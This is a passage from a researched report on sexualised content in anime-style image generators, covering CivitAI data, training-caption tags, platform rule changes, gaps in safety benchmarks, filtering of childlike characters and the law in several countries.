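| September 2023 | 339,205 | 52% |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 59% |
| April 2024 | 1,854,660 | 73% |
| June 2024 | 2,968,333 | 79% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

The share nearly doubled over the two years. About a quarter of the increase came in a single month, when the site was still small, and most of the rest came between September 2023 and June 2024. After that, the share stayed close to 80%. The number of images at the mildest level also rose, from about 16,000 a month to 1.1 million.

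These figures cover only images that users chose to post publicly. CivitAI rates them with Amazon's image-recognition service, other detectors and human reviewers, so a change in the detectors could change the share rated as adult even if the images stayed the same. The figures also combine anime with photorealistic images. About 32% of the models had the promotional tag "anime", but Wagner and Cetinic don't report the share of adult images for anime alone.

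They also ran a program that estimates age and gender on a sample of 40,636 images. It found about six female figures for every male one. Of the images showing women, 85% were rated above the mildest level, compared with 74% of those showing men. The estimated average age was about 24 for women and 31 for men. Some of the gender gap in ratings may come from the detectors, since Leu and colleagues found that such detectors wrongly flag women more often than men. Age estimates for stylised figures are also doubtful, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample probably includes some cartoonish images.

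The models were similarly lopsided, as their creators had added the tag "sexy" to 21% of those tagged "woman" and 1.3% of those tagged "man". Sexual content was less dominant among the most popular adapters than among the images. Judging by their names, six of the 30 most downloaded adapters were for sexual content, and most of the others improved details, corrected hands or changed the style.

Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the real people whom adapters imitate, and kept only answers on which the models largely agreed. This gave 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The method can find only people with a public record, so it misses private individuals. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that 55.8% of the sexual fakes they studied on an anonymous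 forum showed people who were not celebrities.

### Board tags in the training captions

Adapter files often record the captions used in training. In one harmless example from the study, a character adapter was trained on 108 pictures, with captions that mentioned bare shoulders 84 times, a sword 51 times and a kimono 49 times.

Wagner and Cetinic searched the 40,000 most downloaded models for such records and compared the words with a list of 35,559 Danbooru tags and with the vocabulary of CLIP Interrogator, a captioning program. CLIP Interrogator writes longer descriptions from lists of artists, materials and art movements, and its vocabulary includes no explicit sexual terms. Of the about 11,000 models whose tagging system they could identify, more than 70% matched the Danbooru vocabulary and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator.

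The remaining 29,000 models had no readable captions or too few matching words, and their creators may have used other methods. A match also doesn't prove that a program wrote the captions, because downloading pictures from Danbooru with their original tags leaves the same traces as running a tagger on new pictures.

The models of real people are better evidence that the vocabulary has spread beyond anime, because they were presumably trained on photographs. Of these models, 42.6% had tags derived from Danbooru.

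About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from the board's sexual category, and 2.1% had a tag for sexual violence. Many of these tags probably describe sexual training pictures correctly. Leaving them out of the captions would not make the pictures less sexual, and it could make the model more likely to draw sexual content unprompted, as Park and colleagues found with Illustrious. But a tagger can also label a harmless picture as sexual, and the study did not compare captions with pictures to see how often this happens.

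*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which is unrelated to the picture collection of that name, later found the same vocabulary on other sites. The study searched eight model-sharing sites for models advertised for purposes that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. It found 23,947, counting copies and versions separately, and about three-quarters were for sexual content or nudity. The most common trigger words were ordinary board tags for one girl, long hair and a solitary figure. Illustrious was the most common starting checkpoint, used for 7,917 models. Because the search terms came from the sites' rules, these figures cover only models that advertise such uses.

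### The test with "woman" and "man"

In Wagner and Cetinic's test of single-word prompts, the ten most downloaded checkpoints drew mostly nude women and often put the men in professional dress. The researchers also gave the same two prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, from which most of the ten descend. These base models also showed gender bias, but less, which suggests that later training increased a bias they already had.

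Using the same starting noise for every picture makes the comparison between the two words fairer, but it also limits the test to one picture per word from each of the ten checkpoints, or 20 in total. These pictures aren't fully independent, because checkpoints that descend from the same base model can turn the same noise into similar compositions. An unusual starting noise could therefore affect several of them at once. Reliably estimating the rate for any one checkpoint would take several hundred different starting noises for each word.

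One-word prompts are also an extreme case, because added detail, such as a coat, can make a mild result more likely.

### Four possible causes

At least four things could have raised the share of adult images on CivitAI, and Wagner and Cetinic's data can't separate them.

User demand is the simplest explanation. People who wanted sexual images may have joined CivitAI in growing numbers because other sites did not allow such images. Earlier research that Wagner and Cetinic cite found that adult images on CivitAI attracted more engagement than others. This finding is consistent with user demand, but also with a site design that encouraged such images.

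CivitAI's rewards could have had that effect. Users can pay creators in an on-site currency called Buzz and vote for models to appear in online generators. The site also had a leaderboard for people who made models of celebrities. Wagner and Cetinic argue that these rewards favour sensational content and that popular content then shapes what other creators make. The share had levelled off at 80% by the second half of 2024, so any such feedback loop was no longer raising it. This doesn't disprove the loop, since a share can't grow forever. The study has no group of users who lacked the rewards, so it can't measure the effect of the rewards.

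New base models could also have raised the share of adult images without any change in what users wanted, because a checkpoint that draws nudity more readily will produce more adult images from the same prompts. The single-word test weakly supports this explanation. The image records often include the checkpoint's name, so a researcher could calculate the monthly share for each checkpoint. If the share rose within each one, switching between checkpoints could not fully explain the increase.

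The effect of taggers is the hardest to judge. Someone with a sexual training set has a good reason to choose a Danbooru tagger, because its vocabulary describes such pictures and CLIP Interrogator's does not. Sexual adapters would then have board tags even if the tagger had no influence on the images they produce. The study also doesn't show whether the use of these taggers grew along with the share of adult images. A direct test would be to train two adapters on the same harmless photographs, one with board tags and one with ordinary sentences, and compare their images from neutral prompts.

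Wang and colleagues' tests show how hard it is to separate an adapter's effect from that of its base model. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, images from 18 base models averaged 3.07. A sample of 170 models advertised for harmful uses scored 3.12 on the full set of harmful prompts and 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose. The base models' score covers all the prompts, so the choice of prompts may explain part of the larger gap. These scores also include violence and other kinds of harm.

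### The same trend on Pixiv

Pixiv is a useful comparison because it hosts finished pictures, mostly in anime and manga styles, rather than models. Since late October 2022 it has required users to label AI-generated work. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, examined 15.2 million works posted between January 2022 and early January 2024, of which 16% had the AI label.

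Adult works rose from about 20% of new uploads to more than 30% after AI-generated images arrived. By December 2023, AI had produced more than half of the adult works. The share of works with tags for female characters rose from 41% to 53%, while the share with tags for male characters stayed about the same.

A rough calculation suggests that AI images mostly added to what people were already drawing. Weekly uploads rose from about 130,000 to a peak of about 200,000, then fell by about 10%, leaving about 138 works for every 100 uploaded before. If the adult share rose from 20% to 30%, the number of adult works roughly doubled, from 20 to 41. AI accounted for about half of the 41, so people were still producing about 20.

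Until May 2023, 16.4% of AI-generated works on Pixiv linked to Fanbox, a connected subscription service, compared with 5% of works by people. Pixiv then banned AI-generated content from Fanbox and prohibited using AI to imitate a particular artist's style. Uploads of AI work fell significantly, which suggests that money had motivated some of it. But AI still accounted for most adult works on Pixiv seven months later, so income from Fanbox can't have been the only reason for making them.

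The Pixiv figures do not show how much the models or their tags contributed. Wei and Tyson did not record which generators people used, and many may have used the same anime checkpoints as CivitAI's users. Among creators who stated their gender, those who posted AI work were also more likely to be men (about 80%, compared with half of the others). The levels of adult content on the two sites aren't comparable either, because Pixiv's figure counts only restricted works while CivitAI's includes milder images.

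### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Card payment processors prompted many of the recent rule changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in April 2025 CivitAI banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and stopped creators from earning money from content showing real people. These changes did not satisfy the payment company, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would lose card payments from 23 May. CivitAI banned all models of real people that month and cited new AI laws in the US and Europe as part of the reason, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

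In July, Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. CivitAI blocked visitors from the UK later that month. Stability AI banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July. CivitAI's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its online generator.

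CivitAI next separated its general and adult services. It launched a filtered view in August 2025 and later turned it into a separate site that accepted card payments. In the same announcement, CivitAI limited one of its reward currencies to safe-for-work images. This changed the incentives that Wagner and Cetinic had criticised, but their data end before this change. In April 2026 the full catalogue moved to another address, where users could pay only in cryptocurrency, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a marketing page by CivitAI's competitor Sogni.

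The two CivitAI sites can still offer the same model. According to Releasebot's copy of the changelog, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site since November 2026, but both listings share the same files. CivitAI checks the general site's listing for mature content, but a model with a harmless cover picture can still generate whatever it learned to draw in training.

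Many sites' rules don't cover clothed but sexualised poses. Wang and colleagues put 17,499 of the models they studied, or 73%, in a category for sexualised posing, camera angles and props. Only three of the seven sites with published rules prohibited or restricted such content. The category overlaps with nudity and explicit content, so the count doesn't show how many of these models generate clothed figures.

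These changes do not affect files that people have already downloaded. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after CivitAI announced its ban on models of real people, users organised to save these models and uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, the day after the April rules, a large number of CivitAI's models appeared on an archive that publishes no content rules. The number of new models on CivitAI that fit the researchers' definition hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May.

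One study estimates that about 12% of the models it examined were still available after a ban on the original site. Cui and colleagues found that 63.0% of the sexual fine-tuned models on one archive had disappeared from their original site but could still be downloaded. The second figure is much higher partly because it covers only an archive, where deleted models collect. CivitAI now refuses to publish a file already live under another creator's name, but it has no such control over copies on other sites or people's own computers.

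## Implicit sexual poses: what evaluations measure and find

Nearly all published evaluations of image generators count nudity or sexual acts rather than implicit sexual poses, which sexualise a clothed figure without showing a sexual act, so they provide little evidence of how often a model draws such poses or whether filtering its training images makes them rarer.

### What makes a clothed picture sexual

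An artist can sexualise a figure by arching or twisting the body in ways the activity doesn't require, or by showing it from an angle nobody would normally see. A crop that keeps the chest and cuts off the face can have the same effect, even if the person is only standing. A facial expression can also sexualise a figure, as can clothes drawn so tight that they hide very little.

None of these poses is sexual in every picture. A gymnast or a person reaching under a sofa may hold a posture that would look sexual in another scene. A human rater can ask whether the drawing gives the body more sexual emphasis than the scene needs.

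Existing definitions tend to mix posing with clothing. *SafeVision*'s category for highly sexual pictures includes crops of the chest without the face, whatever the posture, as well as very thin swimwear, kissing, and naked bodies with the genitals hidden. A count of these pictures would therefore not be a count of poses. Hive's clean category includes leggings but excludes people wearing only swimwear, so a swimmer standing still would fail on clothing alone.

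NudeNet has the opposite problem. It scores only exposed body parts, so it passes a clothed figure in any pose. Lowering its threshold would only produce more false alarms about skin.

Nudity scores are also hard to compare because studies use different thresholds. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) counts a picture as nude if NudeNet gives any listed body part a score of at least 0.50, while *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.75. A picture whose highest score is 0.6 would count as nude in the first study but not in the second.

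### Why people disagree

How a pose is judged depends on who is looking and what the picture is for. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) notes that a professional artist and a four-year-old child need different standards, and that ideas of what is inappropriate vary between cultures. The instructions for raters in *ImageReward* (2023), a study of which generated images people prefer, describe bare breasts as common in sculpture and painting but generally inappropriate, especially in a Chinese setting. Raters were to accept nudity if the prompt called for art and reject it if the picture showed a real person.

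Raters may also disagree about what a clothed figure's pose means. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticises image-checking systems for treating safety as a fixed property of an image, even though the rules differ between services.

Raters who disagree about how common sexualised poses are can still agree on which model draws more of them. A strict rater might mark 20% of one model's images as sexualised and 12% of another's, while a lenient one marks 9% and 5%. A comparison between models can therefore be more reliable than either model's rate, provided that the same people rate both.

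### Three tests of unsafe images

Schramowski and colleagues released I2P, one of the early standard tests, in 2022. They searched Lexica, a public collection of prompts and images, with 26 words and phrases for unsafe content. They took up to 250 prompts for each and had 4,703 after removing duplicates. Only 1.5% of these used toxic language, but the rest are not necessarily neutral, because the search selected prompts whose images resembled unsafe content.

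The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two detectors flagged 39% of the images overall and 35% of those from prompts in the sexual category. One detector, NudeNet, counted only exposed genitals, and the researchers explicitly allowed "otherwise provocative images". The other, Q16, may have flagged some sexualised poses, but the published rates don't separate these from the other images it flagged.

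Schramowski and colleagues also tested a way to steer the model away from unsafe content while it generates an image. It cut the rate for sexual prompts from 35% to between 23% and 6%, depending on its strength. They found that a medium setting tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, while a stronger one added more clothing, such as a dress. Because they designed the method to change the composition as little as possible, a figure could gain a dress but keep its original pose, and an evaluation using NudeNet would count this as a complete success.

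The "implicit" in ImplicitBench refers to the benchmark's prompts, not to poses. In *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a prompt hints at something without naming it, such as describing an iron tower in Paris to get the Eiffel Tower. For unsafe content, they collected more than 2,000 prompts from Lexica and removed those with words on a list of unsafe terms. They then generated four images per prompt with each of six general-purpose models.

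| Model | Images classified as pornographic | Images flagged for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 9.0% | 33.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.8% | 30.1% |
| SDXL | 5.4% | 30.5% |
| Midjourney | 1.7% | 27.4% |
| DALL-E 2 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.8% | 17.8% |

Violence accounts for much of the last column, so the differences in sexual content are easy to miss there. SDXL produced fewer pornographic images than version 2.1 but slightly more flagged images overall.

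Yang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust their own rates. They say that existing safety checkers catch only some obviously unsafe images and miss milder ones, or those where the unsafe part is small or near the edge, but they used two of these checkers to produce the rates in the table. Sexualised images of clothed characters are among those the checkers would be most likely to miss.

The most thorough of the three is *T2ISafety*, a benchmark presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025. Li, Shi and colleagues had people label 68,000 images and used most of them to train a detector called ImageGuard. Two people labelled each image independently, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then tested 15 general-purpose models with 2,669 prompts, of which 297 sought sexual content.

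*Supplementary materials for T2ISafety* (2025) reports that the share of safe images on the sexual prompts ranged from 27.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 95.7% for PixArt-α. SDXL, the starting point for many anime generators, reached 78.2%. The main paper gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 a rate of 39.1% for the same category, so these figures are less exact than they look.

The definition of "sexual" covers nudity, sexual assault, abuse, exploitation and sexually graphic pictures, and its subcategories include pornography, harassment and sexual acts. Posing has no category of its own. An annotator might call an extreme pose sexually graphic, but would have little guidance on which poses count. A model that draws clothed figures in mildly sexual poses could therefore get a very high safety rate.

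The supplement also checks ImageGuard against people, using images from a model that had not supplied any of its training pictures. It reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected from chance. For toxic content, which includes violence and hate as well as sex, ImageGuard scored 0.656, compared with 0.169 for a detector based on CLIP. The higher score shows only that ImageGuard applies the written definition fairly well, and that definition leaves out implicit sexual poses.

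The benchmark also has 236 neutral prompts, which mention a person's character, appearance, activity or illness and are closer to what an anime test would need. Li, Shi and colleagues used them only to measure the gender, age and race of the people each model drew. Raters could judge the same images for sexualised posing, although the images would still come from general-purpose models.

### Poses as unsafe inputs

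*PoseGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the pose itself as the problem. It studies a video generator that takes a picture of a person and a series of skeletons, which mark the positions of the joints, and animates the person to match. The user doesn't have to describe the pose in words, so a filter for sexual words would not detect it.

They collected 50 unsafe poses from sites including Wikipedia and CivitAI. Some were sexually suggestive, some were discriminatory gestures, and others imitated poses associated with celebrities. They then trained the generator to draw a black image whenever it received one of these poses. The training minimises

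E‖*ε* − *ε_θ*(*z_t*, *t*, *τ*(*p*))‖² + *λ* Σ_*i* E‖*ε* − *ε_θ*(*z_t*⁽*ⁱ*⁾, *t*, *τ*(*p_i*))‖²

As in ordinary diffusion training, *ε* is the added noise and *ε_θ* is the network's prediction of it. *z_t* is a noisy picture in compressed form, and *τ* turns a pose into numbers. The first term uses ordinary pictures with their own poses, *p*, and preserves the model's normal ability. The second term pairs each unsafe pose, *p_i*, with a noisy version of the black image, *z_t*⁽*ⁱ*⁾, and *λ* weights this term. When the researchers trained an adapter instead of the whole model, they used only the second term.

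The table shows how similar the new model's output on unsafe poses was to the original model's. A score of 1 means the outputs are identical, so lower is better. The last column gives FID for ordinary poses, where lower is also better.

| What the researchers trained | Unsafe poses in training | Similarity on unsafe poses | FID on ordinary poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 16.9 |
| Whole model | 1 | 0.08 | 28.6 |
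| Whole model | 32 | 0.25 | 31.4 |
| Adapter | 1 | 0.09 | 33.0 |
| Adapter | 32 | 0.28 | 94.6 |

Training the whole model with the method still changed the output strongly for 32 poses, but reduced quality somewhat. The result for 32 poses is much less convincing with the adapter, which damaged ordinary videos so badly that the low similarity on unsafe poses may be partly due to general damage.

The similarity score also shows only that the output changed, not whether the original was sexual, so a black image would count as a success either way. The ordinary poses came from fashion videos, which are a limited test of false alarms. Kneeling is given as an example of a discriminatory gesture, but people also kneel for ordinary reasons, such as tying a shoelace.

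Small changes to a limb's angle did not bypass the protection in the examples shown, and the model drew the figure normally once a larger change made the pose harmless. This is encouraging, but 32 poses cover very few of the ways a body can be drawn. A skeleton also omits clothing, and an anime generator that works from text may have no skeleton to check.

| Evaluation | Anime models | Neutral prompts | Poses judged separately from nudity |
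|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | None | Not in the main set | No |
| ImplicitBench | None | Not in the unsafe-content test | No |
| T2ISafety | None | 236, not scored for sexual content | No |
| *PoseGuard* | None | Poses instead of text prompts | Poses labelled in advance, but nobody rated the output |

### Sexual content that nobody asked for

Wagner and Cetinic's single-word test used neutral prompts, but its main finding about women was nudity. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, offer a more general way to measure unrequested content. They compare the harm in an image, *H*(*i*), with the harm in its prompt, *H*(*t*), and say that the model has amplified harm if

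*H*(*i*) > *H*(*t*) + *τ*

where *τ* here is a margin that the tester chooses. One of their examples of an unrequested sexual image came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 after a harmless request for a painting in anime style. Their definition of sexual content includes sexualised body parts as well as nudity and sexual acts, so some clothed figures could qualify.

One evaluation method sorts 497,157 prompts, with four images each, into groups by harm score and sets the limit for each group near the 95th percentile of its images' scores. About 5% of the images used to set a limit will therefore exceed it, however mild or sexual they are as a group. To compare two models, a tester has to set the limits with one model and apply them to both, because setting them separately for each model would largely hide the difference.

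*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a model trained only on safe-for-work images. The study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, a Freepik generator that its developers trained on such images. The 1,496 basic prompts described men, women and non-binary people in equal numbers, with positive, negative or neutral traits. Women and non-binary social media users rated 1,200 of the 5,984 images, with three people rating each one.

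The paper reports that 22% of the images contained explicit content "despite Safe for Work (SFW) training", although the prompts did not try to get round the models' safety training. Prompts with unflattering traits, such as a wide nose, led to more sexual images for every gender. The raters largely agreed with one another, which suggests that people can judge such images consistently, at least within a fairly narrow group.

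The 22% figure doesn't isolate the effect of training only on safe images, because the study's abstract doesn't divide it between the two generators and F-Lite has no otherwise identical version trained on unfiltered images. Language models also wrote the descriptions behind three-quarters of the full set and may have added details. The abstract calls the content "explicit" while the introduction calls it "overtly suggestive", a difference that matters for anyone interested in clothed figures. The images were meant to look like photographs rather than anime.

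None of these studies compares how often models trained on filtered and unfiltered data produce suggestive poses. There also appears to be no published evaluation of an anime model trained only on Safebooru or another safe subset. It is therefore unknown whether filtering an imageboard dataset makes sexualised poses rarer. The lower nudity rates in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment don't show that it does, because removing the most explicitly rated images also makes suggestive drawings a larger share of what remains.

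### A test that would answer the question

A researcher could train the same anime generator separately on three sets of pictures: one with every rating, one with only the milder ratings, and a random sample of the first set cut to the size of the second. The random sample would show whether a difference came from removing the sexual pictures or from having fewer pictures. A fourth set, with only pictures rated general, would show whether pictures rated sensitive are the main source of the poses.

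All the models should start from random weights, because an existing checkpoint may already have learned implicit sexual poses. They should also use the same text encoder, training length and caption style. The simplest choice is to leave rating words out of the captions, so that a prompt without rating words is a normal prompt for every model.

The test prompts should ask for adults doing everyday activities, such as cooking or waiting for a train, and use the same wording for men and women. The researchers should remove any image of a figure that looks like a child before raters see it, and report how many they removed from each model's output.

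Raters should see the images in random order without knowing which model made them. They should answer separate questions about nudity and sexualised posing, with the help of a written guide and practice pictures. The practice pictures should include harmless drawings that are easy to misjudge, such as dancers and athletes. *InGuard* (2026) similarly includes harmless prompts close to the boundary in its set of 10,000 test prompts, and it grades the severity of pornographic content instead of giving only a yes or no. Using raters from several countries would show how much the answers depend on culture.

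Nudity and clothed, sexualised figures need separate counts because filtering could turn one into the other. If the filtered model keeps the pose but dresses a figure that the unfiltered model would have drawn nude, the first count falls and the second rises. A researcher who reported only the second count would conclude that filtering had made things worse.

Suppose each of two models generates 1,000 images, and raters find a clothed figure in a sexualised pose in 12% of the unfiltered model's images and 7% of the filtered model's. The gap is 5 percentage points. Its standard error is

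√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0131

or about 1.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.6, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points. Chance in generating the images is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

Random variation in training is harder to rule out. Friedrich and colleagues found that copies of the same model could differ noticeably when only the random numbers changed. If this variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for one pair of models would widen to about −1.1 to 11.1, and the gap might be due entirely to chance. Training five copies on each set and generating 1,000 images from every copy would narrow the interval to roughly 2.3 to 7.7. With three raters per image, the two sets would require 30,000 judgements, or about 83 hours at ten seconds each.

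These calculations treat every image as independent. Images from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 images from 50 prompts contain less information than 1,000 images from 1,000 prompts. It would help to use more prompts with fewer images each, and to give both models the same prompts.

Rater errors would usually make the gap look smaller. If raters recognised 80% of the sexualised poses and wrongly marked 5% of the other images, true rates of 12% and 7% would appear as 14% and 10.25%. The measured gap would be 3.75 points instead of 5. A small measured gap could therefore mean that filtering does little or that the raters had a poor guide. Checking how often the raters agreed would help to distinguish the two.

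An overall rate can also hide a difference between images of men and images of women. In this invented breakdown, half of each model's 1,000 images show women and half show men.

| Figures | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 11% | 9 | 4.5 to 13.5 |
| Men | 4% | 3% | 1 | −1.3 to 3.3 |
| All | 12% | 7% | 5 | 2.4 to 7.6 |

Nearly all the improvement is in the images of women, but the filtered model still sexualises women almost four times as often as men. The bottom row alone does not show either fact.

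## Characters who look like children: filtering and law

Developers who want to keep sexualised images of children out of a training set must first decide which characters are children. This is much harder with drawings than with photographs, and the laws on drawn characters differ between countries.

### Judging a drawn character's age

Unlike a photographed person, a drawn character has no actual age, only an appearance and sometimes an age given in the story, and the two can conflict. Anime artists often give adults large eyes, small noses and smooth faces, which people associate with children. A spirit who is several centuries old may look about ten, while a sixteen-year-old may be drawn with an adult body. Fan artists can also make a character look younger or older than the original series does.

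A filter based on stated ages would let through an old spirit who looks like a child, and couldn't classify characters with no stated age. A filter based on appearance could cover every picture, but it would depend on judgements that people disagree about. Age-estimation programs don't solve this problem, because most of them detect a human face and compare it with photographs of people whose ages are known.

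### Why removing illegal pictures is not enough

Developers can find known abuse images in a dataset by comparing the digital fingerprints of its pictures with lists of fingerprints from earlier cases, but this misses new images. Even if developers removed every abuse image, a diffusion model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content may still be able to combine the two, because these models can combine things they learned separately.

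For this reason, the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human advise developers to remove pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

In principle, a developer can remove either images of children or sexual content from the training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, chose to remove images of children, because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". On Danbooru, sexual content is easier to remove because every picture has a rating for it. There is no equivalent label for age, and removing every picture of a character who might be under 18 could delete a large part of the board.

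Filtering by rating is still not enough, because the milder ratings include both ordinary drawings of children and mildly sexual poses. A model trained on both could learn to combine them, even if every rating were correct and the dataset contained no nudity.

### The test with glasses

Testing a filter by trying to generate abuse images is illegal unless the law exempts authorised testers. Creţu and colleagues instead used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They removed as many pictures of children as they could from two public datasets, trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions, and asked people whether the resulting images showed a child with glasses.

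The best of more than 20 compared methods for detecting children found 93.9% of the pictures with children in a sample from one dataset, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without them. That method included a simple word search, which can flag "celebration" because the word contains "brat". A language model given only the captions found between 59% and 68% of the children, so captions often did not mention them.

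| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Children's pictures that the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Children's pictures left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |

The filter removed about 27% of each dataset. Only about 7% of the pictures in CC3M showed children, so roughly three-quarters of the pictures deleted from it were removed by mistake.

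The last row gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one successful image. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per attempt. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary from the lead researcher's institute, reports that filtering adds up to about ten attempts. That is a small obstacle for someone determined to misuse a model.

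Filtering also made the people in the successful images look older, about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. But it made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted a model to imitate a particular real child.

The protection almost disappeared when the researchers could change the model's weights. After fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, although the children still looked about three years older. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to models with public weights.

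A better detector would not change the second conclusion. To imitate perfect filtering, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after the model's training. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses.

### Older mothers and missing playgrounds

Removing children also changed how the models drew other things. Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often responded to the prompt "mother" with a woman and a baby. The filtered models left out the baby, as intended, but also drew noticeably older women, probably because the filter had removed many pictures of young mothers with their children.

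The filtered model trained on LAION-Face was also worse at drawing playgrounds, while the one trained on CC3M was not. LAION-Face includes only pictures with a human face, and the people at a playground are usually children, so the filter probably removed most of its pictures of playgrounds. CC3M, by contrast, has many pictures without people. A filter with fewer false alarms prevented some of these side effects but caused others. For example, the CC3M model produced fewer playgrounds.

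An overall quality score would not have shown most of this, because the filtered and unfiltered models usually scored about the same. Developers who filter childlike characters out of anime training data should therefore check image quality for particular subjects, such as families and schools, as well as on average.

### What the test shows about anime

The main lesson for anime is that a model can combine concepts it learned separately. This does not depend on photographs, and Sprigatito is a cartoon character. Many anime generators also have public weights, so the finding that fine-tuning can undo a filter matters more for them than for models available only through a company's website.

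The numbers are much less likely to apply to anime, where detectors would probably miss more children because adults and children can have similar faces. In a sample of 10,000 web pictures, human annotators disagreed about the presence of a child in only 63. They would probably disagree far more often about anime characters, and a detector can't be more accurate than the labels used to judge it.

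Glasses are also a limited substitute for sexual content because they change the face, whereas a sexual pose involves the whole body. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test poses or images without faces, so their results can't show how often a filtered model would draw a clothed child in a sexual pose.

### The law in four places

The law usually treats an image that could pass for a photograph more strictly than an obvious drawing. The table is a simplified comparison.

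| | Realistic AI image | Obvious drawing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Same rules as a photograph | Illegal to possess if it meets a narrower test |
| United States | Illegal in many cases, with some disputes where no real child is involved | Illegal if obscene, with a dispute over private possession |
| Japan | Covered if it shows a real child | Outside the child pornography law, but subject to obscenity law |
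| European Union | Covered by the common definition, but not illegal in every country | Depends mainly on national law |

**United Kingdom.** The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and computer-made images that look like photographs. Drawings, cartoons and manga fall under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. To be illegal under that section, an image must be pornographic, must be obscene or grossly offensive, and must either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or show one of several listed sexual acts.

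The 2009 Act explicitly covers images of imaginary children. When signs of age conflict, the test is the predominant impression, so a character who looks like a child can count as one despite some adult features. Stating that the character is 300 years old would not be enough to avoid the law.

The UK has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce abuse material, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

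**United States.** In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors. Congress responded in 2003 with narrower rules. The federal definition of child pornography (18 U.S.C. § 2256) now includes computer images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor, but that rule excludes drawings and cartoons.

Drawings come under section 1466A, which doesn't require the child to exist. Its main offences apply only to obscene images, meaning those that appeal to a sexual interest that the community considers unhealthy, are patently offensive and lack serious artistic or other value. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal judge in Iowa found other parts of the section unconstitutional because they didn't require the full obscenity test. The defendant, a manga collector, later pleaded guilty under the part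 that required it.

The Supreme Court has protected the possession of obscene material at home since 1969. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that precedent to dismiss a possession charge against a man accused of making images with Stable Diffusion. The judge let the production and distribution charges continue, and the government appealed the dismissal.

Japan's 1999 law on child prostitution and child pornography protects real people under 18. When parliament made possession a crime in 2014, it left out manga and anime of imaginary children, after publishers and artists campaigned to protect them. A digital image can still be illegal if it shows a real child. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from photographs of a real girl. Article 175 of the Penal Code prohibits distributing obscene material, whatever the age of the people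 shown.

**European Union.** *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act. Both took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person made without consent, so it does not protect fictional characters.

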